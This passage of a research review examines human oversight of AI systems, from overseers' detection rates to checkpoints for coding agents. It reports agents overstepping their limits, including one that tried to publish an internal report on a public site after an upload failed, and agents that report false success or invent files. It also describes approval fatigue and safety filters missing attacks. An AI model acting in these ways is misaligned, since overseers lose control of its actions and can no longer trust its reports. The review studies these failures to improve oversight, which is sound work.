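That conclusion is right only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. In insulin delivery, missing a dangerous dose could put someone in hospital, while wrongly stopping a safe one might require an extra check. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a false override, the total harm is 250 units with no overseer, 220 with the hesitant colleague, 140 with the recruiter and 80 with the suspicious colleague. The recruiter adds 40 false overrides and removes 30 missed errors, so she is worth having if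 a missed error is more than a third worse than a false override.

Most of her 70 interventions are wrong, even though her false override rate looks low, because that rate applies to 950 correct outputs while her detection rate applies to only 50 errors. This becomes harder to avoid as the software improves. If it made only 10 errors in 1,000 cases and her two rates stayed the same, she would catch 6 errors and introduce about 42 new ones.

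Fifty errors are also too few to measure a detection rate precisely. With 30 caught, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 72 percent. To have a good chance of showing that a new screen raises detection from 60 to 70 percent, a firm would need roughly 350 errors with each version. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong, it would need about 7,000 cases per version to get that many errors. Studies with a few dozen participants and a handful of errors can therefore easily miss an improvement of this size.

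## What improves awareness of machine processing, and does oversight improve with it?

It is fairly easy to make people feel better informed about a machine, but few experiments show that they then catch more of its mistakes. Some remedies do make people less likely to accept wrong outputs, but usually also make them reject more right ones. It is harder to say whether awareness is what helps, because few experiments have both measured awareness and given people wrong outputs to catch.

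### Showing what data the system holds

People can't notice a missing input if the screen doesn't list the inputs. The simplest remedy is to show the data used to produce a result, so that someone with diabetes can see, for example, that her insulin system has no record of her run.

*How Do Users Experience Traceability of AI Systems?* (Schrills and Franke, 2023) compared three displays of this kind in an experiment with 70 people with type 1 diabetes. For every group, the simulated system calculated the insulin dose from 12 values. One group saw only four of them: current glucose, active insulin, carbohydrates in the body and current physical activity. A second group also saw four settings, such as the target glucose level and how strongly the system corrects a high reading. The third group saw all 12 values, including how far one unit of insulin lowers the user's glucose and the risk of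 dangerously low glucose in the next hour.

People who saw more values rated the system as more transparent on the SIPA scale, but only after watching it process 45 cases. Even then, they did not find it significantly more understandable or predictable. Overall, transparency ratings fell slightly over the 60 cases. Schrills and Franke suggest that people with the shortest list needed time to realise that it was incomplete. That seems plausible, since a list of four values does not show that eight others exist. The planned tests did not compare trust between the three displays. Reported workload did not rise significantly with the number of values.

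The fuller displays did not make people significantly better at predicting the system's results either, although people who saw all 12 values spent more than twice as long on the predictions as people who saw four. Two participants had the data but still lacked an explanation. One, who saw everything, wanted to know how much of the dose was for correcting glucose and how much was for food. The other wanted the system to highlight the factors that mattered most for the calculation.

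The experiment included no planted errors, so it can't show whether a fuller display helps people catch them. A fuller display probably helps when the error is a gap the user can recognise, such as an unrecorded run, but is less likely to help when they would have to redo the calculation to notice the error.

### Explaining how the system reached a result

An explanation gives a person reasons for an output, such as the factors that raised or lowered a score. It is meant to let her compare these reasons with what she knows and reject a result that depends on a bad one, but explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong.

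Suppose an applicant describes ten years of relevant experience on video, but the transcript garbles it. The hiring software gives him a score of 43, with the explanation that his answer mentioned little relevant experience. This may accurately describe how the software reached the score, but it gives the recruiter a reason to believe the score and no sign of the error. To check the score, she would have to watch the video, which takes as long with the explanation as without it. Reading a plausible explanation is much quicker and can feel like a check.

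*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, summarises earlier research that fits this account. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced reliance on wrong outputs only when checking the output took less effort than doing the task alone. The recruiter would therefore benefit more from a link to the moment in the video where the applicant talks about his experience. *AI Watchdog* also cites research on two methods that give people something specific to check. A complete worked solution reduced reliance on incorrect answers more than a partial one did, and people verified data analyses better when the system split them into editable steps and assumptions.

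In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) chose questions on which the AI model GPT-5-mini had little confidence and showed people its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model's own 37.7 percent. The rise was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious questions, they used the suggestion as a shortcut.

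Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, which is a little strong, because on average people did no worse on the questions the model got wrong. But those are the questions an overseer is needed for, and the experiment showed no clear benefit on them. The participants were lay people recruited online, and experts might have made better use of the explanations.

### Showing how sure the system is

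An overseer with a long list of cases can't check them all equally well. If the system marks its low-confidence outputs, she can spend her time on those. This works only if the system's confidence is lower when it is wrong than when it is right.

Researchers often measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect result is 100 percent, and 50 percent is no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence scores got about 50 percent on this measure for three sets of questions about detecting deception.

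The researchers also tried sending questions to people when the model's confidence was low. Over 952 questions, this raised accuracy from 68.9 percent for the model alone to 69.3 percent, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy to almost 78 percent, but sorting by confidence achieved hardly any of that gain.

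A confidence score can also mislead the recruiter if it covers only the final step. The hiring program may report high confidence in its score for a transcript even if the transcript is nonsense, so the recruiter needs to see how uncertain the transcription was.

High confidence doesn't stop people from overruling a good system either. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes people who judged whether statements were truthful with the help of a program that was right 90 percent of the time. They were right only 76 percent of the time, so they must have reversed a correct judgment in at least 14 of every 100 cases, and in more if they also corrected some wrong ones. The paper cites a broader 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that working together tends to help when people are better than the AI at the task and to do harm when the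 AI is better.

### Setting out evidence for and against each option

Explanations and confidence scores usually accompany a recommendation, which may lead people to fix on one answer. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative that he calls evaluative AI. The system points out the plausible options and provides evidence for and against each, but it need not recommend one. The person decides which options to explore. A recruiter, for example, would see the reasons for and against inviting an applicant, without a score.

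Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system for estimating whether a house would sell at a low, medium or high price. It calculates the weight of each piece of evidence as

weight = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

where h is an option, such as "high price", and x is a feature of the house. Suppose 60 percent of high-priced houses are in a good location, but only 20 percent of the others are. A good location is then three times as likely if the price is high, and its weight is log 3, or about 1.1 in natural logarithms. A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it. The system adds up the weights of the features to get a total for each option.

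The 302 participants each judged 12 houses, chosen so that the system was right about six and wrong about six. One group saw the system's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction.

| What people saw | Agreed with the system when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Average time for the task |
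|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| Evidence only, for one unnamed price | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for and against every price | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

Showing people the evidence for every price made them much less likely to agree with wrong predictions, took no measurable extra time, and led to the best overall judgments. It also conveyed uncertainty, because people could see when two prices had similar support. People who saw evidence for one price without being told which often ignored it, because they could not tell what it supported.

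The value of this trade depends on how often the system is wrong. In the experiment it was wrong half the time, which favours any display that makes people agree less. If a system were wrong in only 10 of 100 cases, and people agreed with right and wrong outputs at the same rates as in the experiment, the full evidence would prevent about two agreements with wrong outputs compared with a prediction, but would lead people to reject about six more right ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, the full evidence is better only when the system is wrong in more than about a quarter of cases. The true threshold is probably higher, because someone who rejects a wrong price may still choose the other wrong price.

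The evidence itself can also mislead. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. The correct answer was high, but all the participants whose reasoning the researchers analysed in this condition chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI. In the experiment, 375 people estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. Some worked alone, while others saw the system's estimate, the evidence, or both. The evaluative AI group had to click a button to see the evidence on each side. Their estimates were the least accurate on average, although the differences between groups were not significant, and they took about ten seconds longer per case than people who saw only the system's estimate.

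Only 63 percent of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round. When describing how they had decided, people in this group mentioned 1.6 of the facts on average, compared with 3.1 for people who had worked alone. So evidence from a machine may partly replace a person's own reasoning, even when the machine doesn't give a conclusion.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Kornowicz hid the evidence until people asked for it. The system was also right in about three quarters of the cases the experiment drew on, so people had less to gain from disagreeing with it. Each person saw only four cases, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Neither experiment tested people who do such work for a living.

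### Making people judge first

An overseer who records her own judgment before seeing the machine's can compare the two. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures that interrupt automatic acceptance. Le and colleagues describe three designs from this line of research, which includes Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In the first, people answer, then see the recommendation and may revise. In the second, they see the recommendation only if they ask for it. In the third, they must wait 30 seconds.

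Kornowicz reports that Buçinca and colleagues found that recommendations given on request or after a wait reduced overreliance but did not improve performance compared with ordinary explained recommendations. As with evidence displays, people who follow a machine less avoid some of its errors but also miss some of its correct answers.

Forcing measures don't always reduce reliance, though. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who plausibly need them most. The order of advice also matters less than expected in some professional work. In the trial described in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians' overall scores did not differ significantly whether AI gave the first or the second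 opinion.

Judging first also takes more work, since a recruiter who watches every video before she sees its score does all the work the software was supposed to save. She could judge first only for borderline applicants or a random sample, but that would protect only those applicants from her tendency to follow the score.

### Letting people see the system fail

People who have only seen a system succeed may not know what its failures look like or what causes them. Training can teach them both, ideally by having them cause a failure themselves.

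Schrills, van Berkel and Franke tried this with 42 medical students who were learning to examine leg veins for blood clots. The examiner presses an ultrasound probe against the leg. A healthy vein closes under the pressure, but a vein with a clot stays open. An AI system guides the examiner and marks the vein on the image, but it cannot measure the pressure, so if a vein stays open, only the examiner knows whether she pressed hard enough.

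Each student did six examinations, all of them ordinary in the control group. The other two groups replaced the second and fourth with two exercises, which the two groups did in opposite orders. In one exercise, students examined themselves to feel how much pressure closes a vein. In the other, they deliberately pressed too lightly and watched how the system reacted.

The three groups did not differ significantly in SIPA, trust, confidence or the quality of their images. Ratings of the system's usefulness changed over time, and the change differed between groups, mainly because of the students who began with the failed examination. The researchers also discuss an improvement in image quality in that group, but this should not count as evidence that the training worked, because it was not significant (p = .064) and they tested for it after noticing a rise in a graph.

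The study doesn't show that such training is useless either. The groups had only 12 to 16 students. The two raters who scored the images often disagreed, with a kappa between .21 and .39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores that vary this much between raters can easily hide a real improvement. The study also measured how well students supplied the AI with images, not whether they noticed when its output was wrong.

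*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people detected errors in an AI coding assistant's code. Each of 36 people completed six short programming tasks with the assistant. In two tasks, the assistant's code was correct. In two others, it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment exposing the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent error, which passed the checks. People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent errors.

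People caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a failure makes people more alert but the effect wears off almost at once. However, the 11 tasks came from only six people, and people caught 39 percent of silent errors in tasks that came before the visible failure in the same round. An earlier failure is unlikely to make people worse at catching errors than no failure at all, so the 1 in 11 is probably partly due to chance.

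Halfway through, participants learned how well their first three solutions had performed. They caught 28 percent of silent errors before this feedback and 51 percent afterwards. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement. Feedback did not make people's confidence more accurate. In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed a silent error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

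Detection was more closely related to time and skill. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although fixing the code may account for part of the difference. Advanced programmers caught 57 percent of silent errors and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. By the same reasoning, knowing how to judge applicants would help the recruiter more than being used to the software. A firm that plants errors to measure her detection rate could also show her the ones she missed, and repeat this often enough that she remembers what she learned.

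### Designing the overseer's job

All these remedies assume that the overseer wants to find mistakes and understands that this is her job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) looked at what the job is like through four workshops, each with three people who had graded students' work in computer science or psychology. The participants first had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. They then discussed what they needed and designed an interface on paper.

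Most of them began by regrading every answer and comparing the results. They had too little time for this and found it frustrating. One participant said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits. On reflection, the groups preferred to check only some answers, such as those with no points or full points, unusual ones, or those from students who would fail by a few points. Some also liked to pick the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is good for morale but a poor way to find errors.

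The participants wanted four main things: to know their role and responsibilities, to understand the AI system's strengths, weaknesses and reasoning, to contribute something meaningful, and to have either contact with other overseers or a more sociable AI system. Several felt bored, useless or tired. One who set out to protect students from failing unfairly had a better experience than the others in the group. That goal leaves errors in students' favour uncorrected, but it may be a sensible priority if failing a good student is worse than passing a weak one.

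The workshop designs included filters, reminders to take breaks, and a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it would have drawn them back into grading everything. A recruiter who has to click "approve" on every refusal has a similar problem, since the screen makes her job look like getting through a list. Without that button she could concentrate on the doubtful cases, but the firm would need another record of which ones she had checked.

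Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They derive 12 points for designers to consider from this model. For example, an interface can offer overseers varied cases, let them choose the order, and show how their corrections changed the final results. Motivation matters for oversight because it supports the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer.

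Nobody has yet tested whether the participants' designs help people catch more errors, and some features could lead people to catch fewer. A friendly AI character may make the work less lonely but also make people more reluctant to contradict it, and Faas and colleagues acknowledge that it may increase bias. A 20-minute study with 12 people aged 20 to 32 also shows little about how the job would feel after a year.

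The remedies compare as follows.

| Remedy | Level of awareness it mainly supports | Effect on detecting wrong outputs | Cost in time or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the system's data | Perceiving | Not tested in the insulin study, where predictions did not improve significantly | More than twice as long to predict results with 12 values as with four |
| Explaining a result | Understanding | Helps if it makes checking easier than doing the task alone; can otherwise raise agreement with wrong outputs | Time to read the explanation and check it |
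| Showing uncertainty | Predicting where the system may fail | Depends on whether confidence separates right from wrong; almost no gain for Xu and colleagues | Little for the overseer, apart from checking the marked cases |
| Evidence for and against each option | Understanding | Agreement with wrong outputs was 53% instead of 74% for Le and colleagues, with more rejection of right ones; no better decisions for Kornowicz | None measurable in one experiment, about ten seconds per case in the other |
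| Judging first | None directly; it protects the person's own judgment | Less overreliance in some tasks, none in psychiatric risk decisions | Up to the time needed to do the whole task |
| Seeing the system fail | Predicting | Not tested in the ultrasound study; perhaps a brief rise after a visible failure, based on few cases | Practice time, which probably has to recur |
| Better job design | Understanding one's own role as well as the system | Not tested | Design work, and time for breaks, feedback and contact with colleagues |

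## Where can a person check an AI agent that takes many steps on its own?

The hiring program only ranks the applicants, but an AI agent with the same job goes on to take further steps. It gathers information, chooses a step, carries it out with tools such as a web browser or an email account, and uses the result to choose the next step. If the recruiter typed "fill the technician post by the end of the month", the agent would write the advertisement, sort the applications, answer questions, book interviews and send refusals, making hundreds of choices without asking her.

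Programmers were the first to work with such agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each human prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do the work. A language model classified the decisions, so these shares are rough.

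### Five places for a check

A person can check an agent's goal and permissions, its plan, its actions, or its finished result. They can check every action or only the risky or irreversible ones.

| Where she checks | What she can know then | What she can still prevent or undo |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and permissions | What she wants and how earlier runs went, but none of the coming steps | Everything, because nothing has happened |
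| Plan | The steps the agent intends, but not what it will run into or whether it will keep to the plan | Everything |
| Each action | The command about to run, though often not its effects | This action, and earlier ones if they are reversible |
| Risky or irreversible actions only | The same, with more time to look into it | The flagged action, but not a dangerous one that nobody flagged |
| Finished result | What the agent produced and, if there is a good record, what it changed on the way | Only the reversible effects |

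Suppose the agent takes 120 actions an hour and the recruiter needs 20 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 40 minutes, and if the agent waits for every answer, an hour of its work takes an hour and forty minutes. If only six of the actions are irreversible, she can review just those, spend five minutes on each, and finish in 30 minutes. This saves only ten minutes, but she has fifteen times as long for each important decision, enough to open an applicant's file and watch part of the video before a refusal goes out. However, the other 114 actions go ahead unreviewed, and someone must first correctly identify the six irreversible ones.

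### Setting the terms before the agent acts

Permissions limit what an agent can touch, but the agent can't tell from them what the person wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, several participants described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the allowed workspace. Agents also look for another route when someone denies a request, which is useful if the person objected only to opening a particular file but is overreach if they objected to the whole idea. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, until an automated check stopped it.

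Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, want people to set out their reasons in advance as well as their permissions. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent declines meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a clash or a marginal topic. Over a week, most of the declined meetings are with her students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would have approved each refusal if asked, so approving them one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

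Baum and colleagues call the advance instructions a "normative agenda". It contains the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, considerations for cases the rules don't settle (such as her duty to her students), and the conditions under which the agent must hand a case back. She writes the agenda, lets the agent work under it, then reads the record for patterns and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues expect the first version to be incomplete, because people often find out what they care about by seeing it neglected. In terms of meaningful human control, the agenda lets the agent track her long-term commitments as well as her immediate wishes.

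This only works if the software meets three demands. It must be able to represent reasons that have exceptions, not just a flat list of rules. Its records must be readable by the person who inspects them. And a revision must reliably change what the agent does. If a high-risk system can't meet these demands, Baum and colleagues would postpone its use rather than relax them.

Baum and colleagues also argue that responsibility starts before the agent acts, because the person fulfils the duties of her role by writing and maintaining the agenda. If harm happens anyway, she has to answer for it even if she did nothing wrong, which is Kiener's strict answerability applied to agents. The philosopher Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues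 reply that the person had that opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions against that type of harm.

The reply works well for a harm such as leaking a confidential draft, which anyone who delegates their email can guard against. But it depends on how broadly we describe the type of harm. If the type is "harm caused by a message", she is answerable for nearly anything the agent sends, including things no one could have anticipated in an agenda.

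Who else must answer depends on where the process failed. The failure is hers if the agenda never mentioned students, but the provider must answer if the agenda did mention them and the software ignored it. Baum and colleagues leave out the harder cases, in which several agents or several people share the work.

They admit that agendas and inspection records can turn into paperwork that only looks like control. Inspection also comes after the agent has acted. The neglected students can still have their meetings next week, but nobody can recall an unpublished manuscript that the agent has forwarded to six people. For actions that can't be undone, the agenda needs a firm limit or a rule that the agent must ask first.

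### Checking the plan

A person can check an agent's plan while all of its steps can still be changed, and people seem to read plans. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of its plans but only 3 percent of its requests to act. The gap reflects more than attention, because most individual commands are harmless, while a sound plan may still not be what the user had in mind.

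*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether user involvement helps more during planning or during execution. 248 people worked with a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the actions, some could do both, and some neither.

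| What participants could change | Tasks with a correct outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| The actions | 53% |
| The plan | 47% |
| Both | 56% |

These averages do not differ significantly, but the results for individual tasks do. For three tasks, the assistant's original plan scored 5 out of 5 for quality, and participants' edits lowered the average to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the task with the worst plan, the assistant had combined two actions into one step and so missed a transaction. Editing the plan raised the success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. Involvement in execution clearly helped in one task, where the assistant tended to pick a travel itinerary that did not match the request. Even when participants could correct its actions, only about 23 percent got the right outcome, compared with about 5 percent when they could not.

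Neither kind of involvement made people better at judging when to trust the assistant. At most 27 percent of any group judged correctly whether the three flawed plans deserved trust, compared with at least 75 percent for the perfect plans. This would happen if people trusted almost any plan that looked plausible. Being involved in both stages also raised people's workload.

The experiment understates the value of editing plans a little, because edits can only make a perfect plan worse. The participants were also following a task description that someone else had written, so they knew little that the assistant didn't. A recruiter who knows that the workshop manager is away in the second week can improve a plan that otherwise looks flawless. The person's knowledge of the task probably matters more than the chance to edit the plan. In Anthropic's session data, people who seemed at least moderately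 expert in the task reached a verified success in 28 to 33 percent of sessions, compared with 15 percent for novices, even among similar kinds of work.

### Approving every action

A person can check an agent by approving each action, but people who have to click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as "approval fatigue".

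An approval rate of 97 percent could mean that reviewers were fatigued or that 97 percent of the requests were fine. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught six that the check had let through, so adding human review of every request would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

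The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but so may the fact that people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, since they may have been less careful from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic, which was arguing for replacing manual approval in its own product, does not report how often the automated check blocked harmless commands in this test. Even so, such a low refusal rate makes it hard to argue that a person who approves each step is in control.

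One problem is that approval requests often don't show people enough about what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares the approval methods of current products, finds that the most common request, a raw command on a single line, is also one of the least informative. Previews of changes and summaries of plans are much more informative, but products mostly use them for file edits and whole plans. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. This example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request had not shown what the command would do to the files.

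Many people stop approving an agent's actions one by one. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work, so these figures aren't good evidence of growing trust.

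### Keeping people for the irreversible actions

A filter can let an agent's routine actions through and stop the few risky ones. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening by risk as the only approach that promises both low fatigue and high security, but found it only in academic work. In August, Anthropic began making such a filter the default in Claude Code. When the filter blocks an action that looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval each time.

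How much time this leaves for each decision depends on how many actions are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8 percent of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models were irreversible. At that rate, 120 actions would include about one irreversible action rather than six. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where programmers keep old versions of their files, which they can restore. An agent that writes to applicants all day would take far more irreversible actions.

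The word "irreversible" also groups together actions that differ in how far they can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions into three kinds. An agent can fully reverse some actions, such as filling in a draft that nobody has seen. It can only compensate for others, such as a mistaken message, which it can follow with a correction. It can't undo some at all, such as a completed payment. A refusal sent to the wrong applicant can be compensated for if the recruiter notices within the hour, but it is irreversible if the applicant has accepted another job before the correction arrives. A filter based only on the type of action would miss that difference.

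Filters also make mistakes. The safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's filter with artificial examples, and the filter still missed 7 percent of them after improvements. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Agents can start a check themselves by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions take the person little effort and often come at a useful moment. They don't help when the agent is wrong but shows no sign of doubt, which is the case an overseer should worry about most.

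### Seeing what the agent changed

A person who checks the finished result needs to know what the agent did on the way. The easiest source is the agent's own account, but it can be wrong, so it is safer to look at the changes the agent made. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents sometimes report success after a failure or invent a file they could not find, and that the reasoning they write down may not reflect what drove their actions. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warn in *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

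Yang and colleagues built TaskVM, a system for checking an agent that takes many steps on its own. Suppose someone asks an agent to move a briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the announcement to the team have to change, but a flight booking must not. TaskVM lists each of these facts with the value the person wants, the value the agent must preserve, and the value currently on the screen. The person edits the wanted value, and the agent clicks and types in the real applications. A separate verifier checks fresh screenshots before the system marks the task as complete. If the person asks to go back, a preview shows which steps the system can restore and which it can't.

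In an automated test on 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, compared with 18 for an ordinary agent and 17 for one that planned first. TaskVM took more than twice as long as the ordinary agent. The verifier and the agent ran on the same language model, so they may miss the same errors.

In the user study, 37 people supervised recorded agent runs, once with TaskVM and once with a chat window. On seven-point scales, they rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM, and two did with the chat. Participants correctly answered 85 percent of questions about the state of the task with TaskVM and 73 percent with the chat, but only eight people answered such questions in both conditions, too few for a firm conclusion.

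Their interventions were no more successful. In each condition, 18 of the 35 scored attempts had succeeded by the end of the task. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that neither interface made intervening easier. But with about half the attempts succeeding in each condition, about nine people should have succeeded in both by chance, and none did. The study probably gave each person one easy and one hard intervention. If so, the equal totals are weak evidence about either interface. People felt more in control and trusted the agent more, but there is no evidence that they corrected it better. Higher trust could even do harm if it makes them check less.

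A much simpler design splits the work into stages, each of which produces a readable file. *Interpretable Context Methodology* (Van Clief and McDermott, 2026) does this with numbered folders. To make a video, the agent saves its research in one folder, turns it into a script in the next, and then produces the animation. The person can open and edit any file before the next stage starts, and the agent continues from the edited version. Standard version-control software can keep every earlier draft, which makes a bad edit easy to reverse, but it can't undo a stage that sends emails.

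Of 33 users, 30 said they edited most at the first and last stages. At the start they decided what the piece was about, and at the end they traced where the result had departed from those decisions. Van Clief and McDermott think the middle stages needed less correction because the earlier choices left little room for error, but users may also have stopped reading in the middle. The reports come from informal conversations in an invitation-only group, and no controlled study has compared the folder-based method with another. They do suggest that users of a staged process think their attention is most useful at the first and last stages.

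### What overseeing does to the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent takes sustained attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the task. Agents produce more text and actions than anyone can follow, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right because it passes its tests. The agent also takes over the work that used to keep people's skills fresh, as automation did in the process plants Bainbridge described.

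Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an AI agent, a step that Bainbridge did not have to consider. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and these make the next overseer's job harder. This mechanism is plausible but has not yet been observed.

The evidence for the rest is uneven. Anthropic's testers may well have tired during a session, but fatigue, unlike the loss of a skill, goes away after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting decline mostly on programmers' own accounts and on studies of other uses of AI, such as one that measured people's brain activity while they wrote essays.

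New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The data fit that interpretation, though someone who approves every step also has less need to interrupt. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and others happened because the agent was slow or had already done enough. These figures don't measure how many errors people missed. With other companies' agents, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones, so they were less involved where mistakes are probably hardest to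 spot.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies.

| Group | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | She records her own view of a doubtful applicant before she sees the agent's |
| Better-chosen decisions | The agent finishes a batch of related actions and shows her all the changes together |
| Monitoring the oversight | Her firm plants errors, and checks whether her reviews get shorter while her approval rate stays the same |
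| Training | She regularly selects applicants without the agent |
| Workload | She takes fixed breaks and swaps tasks with a colleague |
| Role design | Her targets reward careful checking, and she does not gain from approving |

Most of these have some support from research on older kinds of automation, but the full set is untested on agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring an overseer is also a form of workplace surveillance. A recruiter who knows that her firm times her reviews can also leave the page open without reading it.

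They argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a chain of steps as it unfolds. They accept that better tools would help, but not enough to make up for a shift that is too long. They also argue that better training won't make oversight unnecessary, because the training itself depends on human judgments, which get worse as the overseers tire.

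The last remedy, having someone other than the user oversee the agent, is the hardest to apply. Most people who use an agent oversee it themselves, and they want the job finished. A second person would need enough time and knowledge to follow the work, and paying them could use up much of what the agent saved.
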